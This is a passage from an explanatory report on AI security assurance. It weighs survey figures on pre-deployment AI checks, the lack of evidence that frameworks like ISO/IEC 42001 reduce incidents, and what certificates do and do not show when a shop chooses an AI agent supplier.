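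Extending the established frameworks therefore seems sufficient, provided that the extensions include repeated trials and checks between a system's output and any resulting action. The lack of repeated trials is more worrying because the critics' list omits them too.

### What companies report doing

Surveys suggest that companies have started checking AI before they use it, but the questions are too broad to show what the checks involve. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with the consultancy Accenture, surveyed about 800 business and security leaders and found that 64% of their organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. About 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them once. A supplier questionnaire and a month of red teaming would both count as a process. The respondents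 were leaders in contact with the Forum, so their companies are probably larger and better organised than average. The 24% may matter more than the 64%, because a single assessment goes out of date when the next model arrives.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 97% of organisations reporting a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper AI access controls. That group contained only about 78 organisations, or 13% of the 600 that the Ponemon Institute studied for IBM, all of which had suffered a breach of some kind. Of the breached organisations, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. IBM sells security and AI governance products, so it benefits if readers find these numbers alarming.

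Both surveys rely on what people say about their own employers. Neither covered how many times a company runs each test, whether it sets a numerical limit, or what prompts it to test again. These practices matter most for a system like the shop's.

### Do frameworks prevent incidents?

No published study appears to show that companies which adopt the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 have fewer AI incidents. The closest evidence is about ordinary security. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, a basic certification scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection, all of which the software around the shop's agent also needs. The figure doesn't isolate the scheme's effect, because a company that gets certified is probably more careful in other ways and would have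 made fewer claims anyway.

A proper study of whether frameworks reduce AI incidents would be hard but possible. If 10% of companies with agents have a serious incident in a year and adopting a framework halves that, researchers would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This figure comes from the same formula the shop uses to compare two model versions. Companies would also need to report their incidents honestly, and to have adopted the framework for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. Public incident databases aren't enough for such a study because they don't record how many companies had no incident. An insurer that asks its customers about their controls and later sees their claims is much better placed to do one.

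### What a certificate can show

A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 shows that an independent auditor examined a company's management system and found that it met the standard. The company has named people responsible for risks and keeps records, and the auditor has looked at a sample of those records. A supplier without any of this would be a worrying choice to host the shop's customer records.

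ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and act on them, but the auditor doesn't measure how often the company's agent fails. One company could decide to accept fraud in 2.5% of attempts and another in 25%, and both could earn the same certificate by documenting the decision and following it. A certificate may also cover only one office or one product, so a reader has to check the scope statement to see whether it includes the agent.

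These certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. At the pace of Claude Opus releases between February and July 2026, a company could change models about 18 times before its certificate expired. The certificate can still be valid for the last model, even if that model is easier to deceive than the first, because it covers the company's process for handling changes.

A provider certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still has to show by other means that its high-risk system meets Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, but ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard.

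When the shop compares suppliers, it should therefore ask for the certificate, with its scope statement, and a recent test report. The certificate describes how the supplier works. The test report should state the model version, the safeguards in use, the number of independent attacks and how many succeeded. If a supplier has only the certificate, the shop has to run the tests itself. In either case, it has to test its own instructions and tools.
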